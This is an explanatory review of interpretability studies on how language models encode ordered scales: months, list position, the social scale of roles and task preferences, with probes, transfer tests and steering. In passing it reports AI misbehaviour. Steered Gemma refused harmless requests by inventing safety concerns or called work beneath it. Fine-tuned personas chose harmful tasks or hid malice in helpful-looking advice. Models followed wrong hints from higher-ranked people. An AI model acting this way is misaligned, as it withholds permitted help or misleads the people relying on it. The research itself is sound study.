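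They then adjusted the model's weights to move its activations towards an ideal version of one shape or the other, without training it on the correct answers. The original model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. Training towards evenly spaced points on a line, using linear probes refitted on month questions, raised this to 60.5%, and training towards ideal circles raised it to 73.3%. The circles had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal arithmetic rather than a twelve-month calendar.

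The line had fewer dimensions than the circles, so part of its disadvantage may not be due to shape. But when Todd and colleagues used the same planes and kept the model's own imperfect arrangement as the target, accuracy reached only 61.9%. However, copying the tidier circles from the trained model into the original one raised accuracy by just one point, to 37.3%, so training must also have changed something outside those planes.

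The question can also change the shape. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models sentences about people and dates. For each candidate shape, they searched for a linear projection in which the distances between activations matched that shape, and measured the mismatch on held-out examples. A circle fitted the dates best in all three models when the question was who did something first, but separate clusters fitted best when it was about a season.

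A direction that orders dates under the first question may therefore fail under the second, even when the prompt contains the same dates. The shape was the same in all three models each time, but Tiblias and colleagues fitted a new projection for every case, so the match in shape does not show that the directions match.

### First fact, second fact

Position in a list is another ordinal scale. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one person. Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, first with a question about the first fact and then with a question about the second. Zhou calls the average difference over many lists an ordinal vector. It connects two positions in the list, so it isn't an ordinal direction, meaning a single line that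 orders all of them.

If the vector encodes position, it should stay the same when the names change and reverse when the two facts swap places. The table gives the cosine for each change. It also shows how often adding the vector to a question about one of four facts made the model answer with a different, intended fact. For the last column, Zhou instead inserted the activation the model computes when asked about the intended fact, which gives a rough upper limit on this rate.

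| Model | Cosine, new names | Cosine, facts swapped | Vector added | Own activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.97 | −0.96 | 72.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | −0.85 | 48.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | −0.93 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.92 | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.94 | −0.94 | 55.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.93 | 34.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.88 | −0.82 | 53.9% | 96.4% |
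| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | −0.85 | 36.2% | 91.9% |

The cosines for new names were between 0.92 and 0.97 in the six Qwen models. They were lower in Gemma, and lowest (0.76) in the version of Gemma-3-4B without instruction training. Random directions almost never produced the intended answer. Unlike most of the number studies, these transfer tests measure effects on behaviour. But a high cosine doesn't guarantee a large effect, as the Qwen3-8B results show.

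The vector works only in some layers. In the Qwen models, it produced the intended answer at least 10% of the time only between 63% and 86% of the model's depth. In Gemma-3-4B, its success rate fell from 44.3% at one layer to zero at the next. Zhou computed a new vector at every layer tested, so the drop doesn't come from reusing a direction from an earlier layer. In early layers, a probe-like analysis can already decode the position, but even inserting the model's own activation for the other question has no effect. In late layers, the activation increasingly contains the answer itself.

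The prompt format also changed how often the vector worked, but barely changed the geometry. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the vector worked 72.2% of the time with a plain prompt and 48.0% with the model's chat template, while the cosine for new names was 0.93 and 0.92, respectively. Vectors computed from lists still worked on short paragraphs, but less often, succeeding 44.5% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama.

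The four positions form the corners of a tetrahedron rather than a line, so a direction can be found for any order of the four. In Zhou's vectors, the step from first to second plus the step from second to third closely matches the step from first to third, but this would be true of any fixed set of points, whether or not they lie on a line. In lists of eight facts, the positions form a bent chain whose links get shorter, with the last link 13–44% as long as the first. The vectors work best for the first fact and less well for the positions that are close together.

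The model begins to track order of mention only partway through training. Zhou repeated the test on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After 5 billion tokens of training, swapping the facts left the vector almost unchanged, with a cosine of +0.98, which suggests that it followed the people's names. After 42 billion tokens the cosine was −0.61, so the vector reversed when the facts were swapped.

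## Social scale: from a worried parent to a central bank governor

Social roles have no official ranking, but a worried parent, a hospital administrator and a head of state act on increasingly large scales. Qin and colleagues looked for a direction that orders such roles by scale and called it the Granularity Axis. They tested it across layers, wordings and models with more controls than most of the studies discussed so far.

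### Seventy-five roles on five levels

Level 1 consists of individuals, level 2 of informal groups, level 3 of formal organisations, level 4 of institutions that span many organisations, and level 5 of nations and international bodies. Each level has 15 roles with short descriptions. The Worried Parent at level 1 thinks about family needs and personal budgets, while the Central Bank Governor at level 4 sets monetary policy for a whole economy. A language model helped draft the list, and one of the researchers revised it.

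Each model played every role under five wordings of the instruction and answered 240 general questions each time, such as "What makes negotiation successful?" That makes 75 × 5 × 240 = 90,000 answers per model. Averaging the activations over a role's answers gives one vector per role, and the axis is

g = mean(levels 4 and 5) − mean(levels 1 and 2)

This calculation leaves out both level 3 and the order within each pair, so level 1 need not fall below level 2, nor level 4 below level 5.

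The table shows where the middle levels fall in four models when the level 1 average is set to 0 and the level 5 average to 100.

| Model | Layer | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 46 | 74 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 41 | 72 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 49 | 71 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45 | 40 | 68 | 93 |

The levels are spaced similarly in the two model families. The step from individuals to community groups covers 40–49% of the range, and the step from level 4 to level 5 covers 3–7%.

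### Layers, wordings and models

In Qwen3-8B, the average scores for the five levels were in the right order at every layer from 8 to 35, the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were in order from layer 6 to 31, also the last. The Spearman correlation between the roles' levels and their scores stayed between 0.91 and 0.96 across layers in both models. The order held at 59 of 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and at all 80 in Llama-3.1-70B.

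These are refit results, so the direction could turn a long way between layers without affecting them.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) tests whether the order of personas itself persists between layers. In Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the average Spearman correlations for three principal components were 0.85, 0.70 and 0.70. That is fairly stable, but these averages, like Henry's cosines, ignore sign, so they can't show whether the order reversed.

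Changing the wording of the instruction made little difference to the Granularity Axis. Across all five wordings, the Spearman correlation was 0.94–0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.93–0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the wordings name the role's level, but the order also held for the two that don't. However, those two still include the role's description, which often indicates the scale with a reference to "a few hundred households" or an entire population.

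Transfer tests gave similar results. When Qin and colleagues held out some of the wordings, the correlation on them was 0.95 in Qwen and 0.94 in Llama. When they held out questions, it was 0.95 in both models. But the same 75 roles appear on both sides of these splits, so neither test shows whether the axis can place a new role. When they held out roles, the correlation was still 0.93 in both models, though Qwen's level averages were no longer in perfect order.

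The comparison between models also refits the axis for each one. The first principal component explains 52.6% of the variance among roles in Qwen3-8B and 46.0% in Qwen3-32B. In Llama, the axis alone explains 39.8% in the 8B model, while the first component explains 31.2% in the 70B model. Larger models may therefore represent more of the other differences between roles. But layer matters more than model size, since the first component's share ranges from 29% to 68% across the layers of Llama-3.1-70B.

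### Are levels 4 and 5 really different?

A Spearman correlation of 0.95 is close to the maximum here, because ties between the 15 roles on each level limit it to 0.98. But it is weak evidence about the order at the top of the scale, because a direction that ordered the first three levels perfectly and shuffled the 30 roles on levels 4 and 5 at random would still score about 0.93.

The gap between the top two levels, 4 and 5, also wasn't significant in permutation tests, where Qin and colleagues shuffled the labels and rebuilt the axis. In both models, 32% of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the real one. The overall rank correlation wasn't significant either. But the real axis had a cosine above 0.95 with the first principal component in both models, and only about 0.1% of shuffles gave a cosine as high. Since that component is computed without labels, this is good evidence that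 the largest difference among these roles follows the levels at least roughly.

The labels may partly explain the small gap at the top. Five people independently assigned the 75 roles to levels using only the names and descriptions. All five chose the same level for 73% of roles, and their median matched the original level for 88%. The median placed the other nine roles one level higher. For example, the Central Bank Governor and the Education Minister moved from level 4 to level 5, and the Volunteer Fire Chief moved from level 2 to level 3.

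With the raters' labels, the level averages stayed in order in all four models. The gap between levels 4 and 5 was still the smallest, but it grew by 24–88%, so some of the original blurring probably came from roles assigned to the wrong level. The boundary is hard to draw because many level 4 roles involve running something on a national scale, and level 5 includes nations.

Qin and colleagues also tried all 26,244 combinations of plausible levels for ten borderline roles. The averages kept their order every time, although in the worst case the top gap in Llama shrank from 0.124 to 0.026.

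### Giving every role the same answer

The model writes different answers as a head of state than as a worried parent, so the axis might only reflect the words it has just produced. To rule this out, Qin and colleagues ran the same prewritten answer to a question through the model after every role instruction. Since the answer's tokens were identical for all roles, any difference in their activations had to come from the instruction. The researchers also took activations at three earlier points in the prompt and built a new axis at each.

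The researchers did this with the original roles and with a new set of matched descriptions in eight domains. In healthcare, for example, the descriptions run from one person deciding about their own needs, through a neighbourhood group, a service organisation and a regional institution, to a national authority. They wrote each description in a neutral or urgent tone and in ordinary or formal language. This matters because many of the original level 1 roles, such as the Anxious Patient and the Grieving Widow, are in distress.

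The table gives the Spearman correlation for the 75 original roles. The variance columns give the share of variance that scale explains after accounting for domain and tone. They use single measurements on the matched descriptions.

| Source of activation | Qwen3-8B, Spearman | Qwen3-8B, variance | Llama-3.1-8B, Spearman | Llama-3.1-8B, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of role instruction | 0.965 | 93.7% | 0.940 | 74.3% |
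| End of question | 0.943 | 55.3% | 0.954 | 38.1% |
| Just before the answer | 0.958 | 86.4% | 0.932 | 71.4% |
| Identical answer | 0.934 | 3.6% | 0.964 | 15.3% |

The order holds when every role is given the same prewritten answer, so it doesn't depend on the model writing different words for different roles. But the order is based on averages over 240 combinations of wording and question. In single measurements with these shared answers, scale explains only 3.6% of the remaining variance in Qwen. Much of the rest presumably comes from the questions, since each has its own prewritten answer.

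The axes at different points are also not interchangeable. In Qwen, the axis from the role instruction and the original axis from the model's own answers both order the roles, but their cosine is only 0.16. Swapping one for the other could still keep the role averages in order, but it would make scores for individual answers much noisier.

For the matched descriptions, Qin and colleagues also built the axis from seven domains and applied it unchanged to the eighth. The average Spearman correlation was 0.93–0.99 in Qwen and 0.89–1.00 in Llama, depending on where in the text they took the activation. At two of the four positions, Llama ordered all five levels perfectly in all eight domains. The top two levels can therefore separate when their descriptions clearly differ. But the transfer is fairly easy because every domain uses the same sentence frames, with "regional institution" at level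 4 and "national authority" at level 5.

Formal language had a large effect on the scores. According to the regression coefficients, switching from ordinary to formal language moved a mid-scale role by the equivalent of 0.7 to 2.5 levels. For the identical answer in Qwen, the shift was about two levels, enough for a formally worded community group to score above a regional institution described in ordinary language. Urgency usually had a smaller effect. Scale still affected the scores when tone was held constant, so the axis reflects both scale and tone.

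### Titles, authority and vocabulary

The original roles also differ in how official they sound. Qin and colleagues classify each one as generic ("Single Parent"), specific ("Museum Director") or title-heavy ("Military General"). All 15 roles at level 1 are generic, all at level 3 are specific, and all at level 4 are title-heavy. Across the published list, this three-way label has a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with level. A model could therefore order the roles nearly as well as the axis does using only how official they sound.

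One control gives good evidence against this explanation at the bottom of the scale. Among the 28 generic roles, which are all on levels 1 and 2, the Spearman correlation between score and level was 0.864 in both models. This is the maximum possible with so many ties, though it is lower than the overall figure, so every generic group role must have scored above every individual one. The control can't test the explanation at the top of the scale, where nearly all the roles have impressive titles.

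The order was also weaker in some subject areas. In series of related roles at increasing levels, the economic roles were out of order in both 8B models, and the health roles were out of order in Llama.

Vocabulary is harder to rule out as an explanation. In an exploratory regression that used word lists to control for the wording of the generated answers, scale had no significant remaining effect (p = 0.23). Qin and colleagues consider the word lists crude and rely on the identical-answer test instead. That test removes differences in the answers, but the instructions still differ in wording. A lexical baseline on the descriptions would show how much of the order can be recovered from their words alone.

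Models also respond to degrees of authority, which rises with social scale. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models medical questions with a hint endorsing a wrong answer. They attributed the hint to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The higher the rank, the more often the models followed the hint. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B.

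Joswin and colleagues then subtracted the activation under the student's hint from the activation under the physician's hint. Adding this difference on the same question made the models much more likely to follow a lower-ranked person's hint, but adding the average difference over all questions had almost no effect. They conclude that the models have no general direction for trusting authority. Another explanation is that each difference partly encodes a push towards a particular answer letter, and these pushes cancel when averaged over questions with different letters. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an authority direction that contributes to the Granularity Axis. It also tested the authority of someone giving the model a hint rather than the authority of a role the model plays.

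### The Assistant Axis as a precedent

The 240 questions come from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), an earlier study of 275 characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its axis is the difference between a model's average activation as the default assistant and its average activation when playing other characters. The largest principal component of the 275 characters has a cosine similarity above 0.60 with this axis at every layer. According to Anthropic's summary, roles such as consultant and analyst lie at one end of that component, and ghosts and hermits at the other.

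With this broader set of roles, the contrast between individual and collective roles was only the second component, and not in Gemma. Both studies used Qwen3-32B, so the leading component in a single model depends on which roles the researchers include. Social scale dominates in Qin and colleagues' data at least partly because they chose roles that differ in scale.

The earlier study also provides a stronger comparison between model families. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that the characters' positions on the first component correlate above 0.92 between the three models. The characters have no assigned levels, so this agreement can't come from fitting each model to the same ranks. But the first component doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the default assistant wasn't at either end. *The Assistant Axis* therefore recommends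 the difference of means, which fixes the direction's meaning in advance.

The researchers also ran a transfer test, adding the axis from two instruction-trained models to their base models without refitting it. The base models then completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists, consultants and similar roles more often. This suggests that part of the axis exists before a model learns to be an assistant.

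The Granularity Axis overlaps only moderately with the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Qin and colleagues removed the Assistant Axis from the role vectors, the remaining part of the Granularity Axis still ordered the levels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 in both models. Similarity to the default assistant therefore doesn't explain the order.

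### Steering towards the individual or the institution

To test whether the axis affects what models write, Qin and colleagues added it to the activations with a coefficient of +4 or −4. They used 40 general policy questions, such as how to deal with rising housing costs, and 12 local ones, such as how a family should adjust its grocery budget. A language model rated each answer from 1 (individual) to 5 (societal) and flagged any that were repetitive or incoherent.

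| Model and questions | Rating at −4 | Rating at 0 | Rating at +4 | Degenerate at −4 / 0 / +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, local | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 | 42.5 / 0 / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, local | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 | 0 / 8.3 / 0% |

All the ratings moved in the expected direction. Random directions and the Assistant Axis didn't produce the same movement. Qwen's answers to general questions were already rated close to 5, so they had almost no room to rise. Human judges comparing answers at +4 and −4 picked the +4 answer as more societal 86–90% of the time for Llama, but only 64–75% for Qwen.

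Llama's largest shift, at −4, is also the least reliable, because 42.5% of the answers were degenerate. The rating was still 3.00 after the researchers removed them, but only 23 of the 40 answers remained. In a smaller test with five questions per setting, every Llama answer was degenerate at −8, −12 and +12, while none of Qwen's were. Qwen's ratings on local questions rose from 2.6 without steering to 3.2 at +8 and 4.0 at +12. This gradual rise is what one would expect from an ordinal direction, though five questions is a very small sample.

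Part of the difference between the models may come from how strong the steering is relative to each model's scale. The level 1 and level 5 averages are 22.7 units apart in Qwen3-8B and only 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the steering vectors had a length of 1, a coefficient of 4 would cover 18% of that distance in Qwen and 95% in Llama. Setting the coefficient as a fraction of each model's own range would make the comparison fairer.

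### Is social scale a "representational primitive"?

Qin and colleagues conclude that social scale is a "representational primitive", a basic dimension that models use to organise roles and not just a matter of style. They argue that the axis matches the direction in which roles vary most, places a level they left out when building it, appears in two model families and changes what the models write.

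These results support the narrower claim that the models reliably place individuals below community groups, community groups below organisations, and organisations below national and international roles. The spacing is similar in all four models, so this order is unlikely to be an accident of one fit. The order of the top two levels is much less certain, and the instructions may supply many of the cues that produce the rest of the order.

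"Primitive" also suggests a single basic component, but the axis responds strongly to formality and changes between the instruction and the answer. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that scale, time horizon, authority and formality can collapse into one axis, and that several dimensions may describe the roles better. Their matched descriptions already vary tone independently of scale, and could help separate these components if future versions did the same for authority and time horizon.

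## Strength of preference: one direction tested across layers, personas and models

Qin and colleagues had to assign social roles to levels themselves, and their human raters disagreed with some of the assignments. Gilg and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their scale on a model's choices. They measured how strongly a model prefers one task to another, looked for a direction that orders tasks by preference, and applied that direction unchanged at other layers and under other prompts.

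### From choices to a score

Gilg and colleagues repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and let each model choose which one to complete. "Preference" here means only that a model reliably picks some tasks over others. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included competition maths problems, requests for stories and harmful requests, such as how to bribe an employee. They randomised the order of each pair so that a tendency to pick the first task would not favour any particular task.

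They then gave every task a number, its utility μ, chosen to make the observed choices as likely as possible. An earlier write-up of the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

P(model picks A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have equal utilities, the model picks each half the time. A gap of 1 means it picks the higher one 84% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98%. The gaps between utilities therefore carry information, unlike the gaps between ranks on an ordinal scale. In the earlier work on Gemma, about 15 comparisons per task were enough, and utilities from repeated runs had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

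To get the probe's input, the researchers ran each task through the model by itself, with no choice to make, and took the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model would begin to answer. They fitted a ridge regression to predict the task's utility from this activation, using 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 to set the penalty and 1,000 for testing. The test utilities came from a separate round of choices.

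### How much the task description explains

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual utilities.

| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

There are too many held-out tasks here for luck to plausibly explain the result, although it could for a scale of five adjectives. A more serious worry is that the probe recognises topics. Gemma's utilities are high for maths and low for harmful requests, so a probe could score well by detecting maths. For the last column, Gilg and colleagues therefore trained the probe on 13 of the 14 topics, predicted the utilities in the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The correlation fell only slightly.

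The text-encoder baseline did worse than the probes in both models, and the gap was wider on new topics. The strength of this evidence depends on the encoder. *models have linear representations of what tasks they like* first used one with only 22 million parameters, which reached 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. After a reader objected that the comparison was unfair, the researchers tried an 8-billion-parameter encoder, which came close to the base version of Gemma's 0.63.

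A good description of a task therefore explains much of its utility. The chat model's activations predict utility more accurately, but the extra accuracy may not all come from preference. Chat training might teach a model to gather information about the task at the end of the user's message, where the probe reads it. The discussion under the write-up does not rule this out.

### Reading a matrix of layers

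Refitting the direction at 20 of Gemma's 62 layers shows that the correlation varies smoothly with depth. It is already about 0.6 at layer 2, climbs to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, and then declines slowly. At the end-of-message token, it reaches its peak of 0.825 at layer 32.

This curve can't show whether the layers share a direction. To find out, Gilg and colleagues took the probe from each layer and applied it, without refitting, to the activations at every other layer. The results form a matrix with one row for each training layer and one column for each test layer. Here is an example with invented numbers:

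| Probe trained at | Tested at layer 5 | Tested at layer 30 | Tested at layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 30 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Layer 50 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the refit results (0.7, 0.8 and 0.8). The other cells contain the transfer tests, and the refit results would be the same whether those cells were all 0 or all 0.8. In this example, layers 30 and 50 share a direction, while layer 5 has the information along a different one.

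Neuroscientists use the same kind of matrix with moments in time in place of layers. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* (2014) trains a classifier on brain recordings from each moment after a sound and tests it at all the others. *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory* explains that a stable code produces a rectangular block of high values, whereas a changing code produces them only along the diagonal. If two classifiers each work at the moment they were trained on but not at the other's, *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* infers that the underlying patterns of activity differ.

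Gemma's matrix has a large block from about layer 26 onward, where a probe from one layer predicts utilities at any other layer in the block nearly as well as that layer's own probe. Probes from early layers do poorly at late layers, and vice versa. Since the early probes work at their own layers, those layers must represent utility, or at least some feature that predicts it, along a different axis.

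The cosines between probe weights follow the same pattern. Weights from layers 2–17 are close to perpendicular to those from layers 29–59, while any two sets from the later group have a cosine of at least 0.5, which is an angle of at most 60 degrees. If the noise in the activations had the same spread in every direction, a cosine of 0.5 would lower a correlation of 0.83 to about 0.60, a much larger loss than the matrix shows.

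The explanation is probably that activation coordinates vary together. Suppose that two coordinates are always equal, so every activation has the form (s, s). A probe with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet both give every item the score s. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores of two probes w₁ and w₂ is

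w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The cosine is the same expression without Σ. Sadeghi and Becker make the related point that the pattern of activation that goes with a probe's score is Σw, not w. In the example, both probes have the same pattern, (1, 1), so comparing patterns would reveal the agreement that the cosine of the weights misses.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference vector is "a single axis held stable across most of the network", but layers 26–59 make up only a little over half of Gemma. Some stability is also expected because the layers share a residual stream. Still, the correlations in the matrix keep their sign, so a reversal would have appeared as a negative correlation, whereas Henry's absolute cosines would hide it.

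### Personas that change the right order

A size direction should rank "gigantic" above "tiny" whatever the prompt, but a prompt can change the correct order of preferences. If a model plays someone who hates maths, a preference direction should rank maths problems near the bottom. A direction that still ranked them highly would be stable, but it would fail to track the change in preference.

Simple instructions shift the model's choices and the probe's scores together. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measured how much each changed. The two changes had a correlation of about 0.95 for tasks about the named subject, and 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a maths problem that mentioned cheese. In another test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the character either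 loved or disliked something. When 50 tasks were ranked by the difference in probe score between the two versions, the matching task came first in 36 of 40 cases in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

Personas change many preferences at once. The researchers tried 15 on Gemma and selected six whose choices differed from one another: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadistic villain they call "evil", and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The seventh persona was the Assistant, the model's default behaviour with no persona prompt. They measured utilities and trained a probe for each of the seven, then applied each probe to the other six personas' activations.

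A probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences would give each task the same score whichever persona was active, so its scores could match another persona's utilities only as far as the two personas agreed. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a perfect copy of the Assistant's preferences would also score −0.146 on evil. Noise in the probe could move that correlation towards zero, but not above it. The Assistant's probe reached a correlation of +0.243 on the evil persona's activations.

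The probes beat this baseline in all 42 pairs of different personas. The correlation averaged about 0.44 and stayed near that level across the five layers tested, from 25 to 53. A probe's accuracy on its own persona poorly predicted how well it transferred. The contrarian's probe was the least accurate on its own persona but transferred best, while the slacker's was the most accurate and transferred worst. One possible reason for the slacker's result is that a slacker's choices depend mostly on how much work a task takes, which a probe can learn without representing anything about preference in general.

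The transfer is only partial, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. Across the 30 pairs that don't involve the Assistant, a probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona whose activations it was reading, and 0.674 with those of the persona it was trained on. The scores therefore partly reflect the new persona's preferences but keep much of the training persona's ranking. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

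The weights of the seven probes have an average cosine of only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues argue that this doesn't imply different features, and the example of perpendicular probes with identical scores supports them, though the example doesn't establish that the features are the same. A split-half check like Henry's would show how low a cosine to expect from estimation error alone.

Under the evil persona, the scores of harmful and harmless tasks reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers applied the probe to prewritten answers. Harmful answers scored 4.52 points below harmless ones for the Assistant and 1.15 points above them for the evil persona. In Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse. When the researchers applied the probe to the user's message instead of the answer, the scores didn't reverse in either model.

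### A persona in the weights

Developers can also give a model a new character by fine-tuning it, which changes the weights instead of the prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to behave like a sadist. It then picked the harmful task in 78% of the relevant pairs.

The probes barely transferred between the original model and the fine-tuned sadist. The original model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities when applied to the sadist's activations, and the reverse test gave +0.05. Each probe worked well on its own model, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71 respectively. The fine-tuned model therefore has a direction for its preferences, but the original probe doesn't capture it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning installs preferences that are at least partly distinct, whereas a persona prompt reuses more of what is already there.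 Tsatsos's safety probes kept working through much heavier further training, but that training wasn't meant to reverse what the probes measured.

The comparison between prompts and weights is confounded, because the 42 persona pairs come from Gemma and the fine-tuned sadist from Qwen. The result also depends on the character. In *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a sadist created by a prompt alone gave a correlation of −0.16 on Gemma, while a milder villain gave 0.38, so an extreme sadist can make the probe fail without any change to the weights. The fine-tuned sadist's −0.10 should also be compared with the correlation between its utilities and the original model's. Its favourite topics are roughly the reverse of the original model's, and if that correlation is well below −0.10, the probe still picked up some of the change.

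The probe did transfer to fine-tuned personas in a smaller model. Gilg and colleagues applied the original Llama-3.1-8B's probe to eleven fine-tuned versions of the model, with characters such as sarcastic, poetic and loving, and it beat the baseline on all of them. One version, trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, had utilities that correlated at −0.14 with the original model's, and the probe reached 0.25. Both figures are almost the same as for the evil prompt in Gemma. These results used the best of five layers for each character, which inflates them somewhat. Testing the same sadistic persona in one model, both as a prompt and through fine-tuning, would separate the effects of the character, the model and the method.

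### Reading a preference and changing it

To test whether Gemma uses the direction, Gilg and colleagues showed it two tasks, added the preference vector to the tokens of one and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23, the probability of choosing the boosted task was 0.99, and reversing the signs lowered it to 0.01. The change to each activation was only 6% of the activation's typical length. The same vector, trained on the Assistant, also worked under all six persona prompts, where the probability moved from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

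Steering also changed the model's answers to open questions, though not always steadily in one direction. As the strength went from negative to positive, the model's stated willingness to do a task rose from 0 to 12 on a nominal 1-to-10 scale, but it cooperated most near the middle of the strength range. With strong negative steering, it refused harmless requests by inventing safety concerns, and with strong positive steering, it refused work, saying it was beneath it. The effect also depended on the persona. Positive steering raised a judge's rating of the evil persona's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9 but left the Assistant's near the minimum.

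The layers where steering works in Gemma are not the ones where the probe is most accurate:

| Measurement | Tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strongly affects the choice | Tasks | 17–26, peak at 23 |
| Probe is most accurate | End of message | 26–35, peak at 32 |
| Probes from different layers are interchangeable | End of message | 26–59 |
| Copying an activation usually reverses the choice | End of message | 28–34 |

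The second column suggests that steering failed at later layers because it acts on the tokens of the tasks, while the probe reads the end of the message, where the model gathers the result. The failure wasn't caused by using a direction from another layer, since the test used each layer's own probe.

The experiment in the last row supports this account. The researchers ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activation from the end of that message into the original run. The model usually switched to the other task when they copied the activation at one of layers 28–34, but hardly ever at layer 35 or later. By then, the model has already read the choice from this token. The probe still predicts utilities there for more than 20 layers afterward, so the activations in much of the stable block may no longer affect the choice. Steering also works best at layer 23, just before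 the block begins, so the best evidence that the model uses the direction comes from outside the layers where it is most stable.

The gap between probe accuracy and steering effect is larger in Qwen. Its probe was slightly more accurate than the one used to steer Gemma (0.946 against 0.874), but steering moved the probability of a choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. None of the six layers tested did better. Increasing the strength up to 40-fold gave shifts between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady trend. The test used only ten pairs of tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and earlier work found that such models respond less to steering along a single direction.

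The probe's weights may also be the wrong vector to add, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests a remedy on 50 concepts. The method identifies the directions at each layer that most influence later computation, then trains a probe that can use only those. The typical steering effect rose by 118% in a Gemma model, 57% in a Qwen model, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on directions that predict a concept but hardly influence the model.

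Two other studies find the same gap in yes-or-no tasks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truth probe down into features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing features chosen for both their closeness to the probe's direction and how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, about three times as often as removing features chosen for closeness alone. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question.

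### Removing the direction once, then repeatedly

Removing the vector barely changed Gemma's choices, although adding it seems to control them. Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token and asked the model to choose again. The choices matched the original ones in 98–99% of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with 75–96% matching.

The random result is surprising because removing a random direction in Gemma's 5,376 dimensions typically takes away only about 1.4% of an activation's length, and random steering at up to 6% had no effect. But the two measures differ. Random steering could change many individual choices in both directions without moving the average, and the removal also affected tokens outside the two tasks. Whatever the explanation, Gemma can make its usual choices without the preference vector. Gilg and colleagues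 suggest that the computation is spread over many directions, or that removing one direction out of thousands is too small a change to matter.

They tested the first idea by looking for more directions. They trained a probe at layer 32, removed its direction from all the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. On new tasks from familiar topics, accuracy barely fell, which means many perpendicular directions predict utility. On new topics, accuracy fell sharply after the first removal. The later probes had apparently learned facts about particular topics, such as which kinds of maths problem the model likes, that didn't help on other topics. Without the test on new topics, the first direction would have looked no more important than the later ones.

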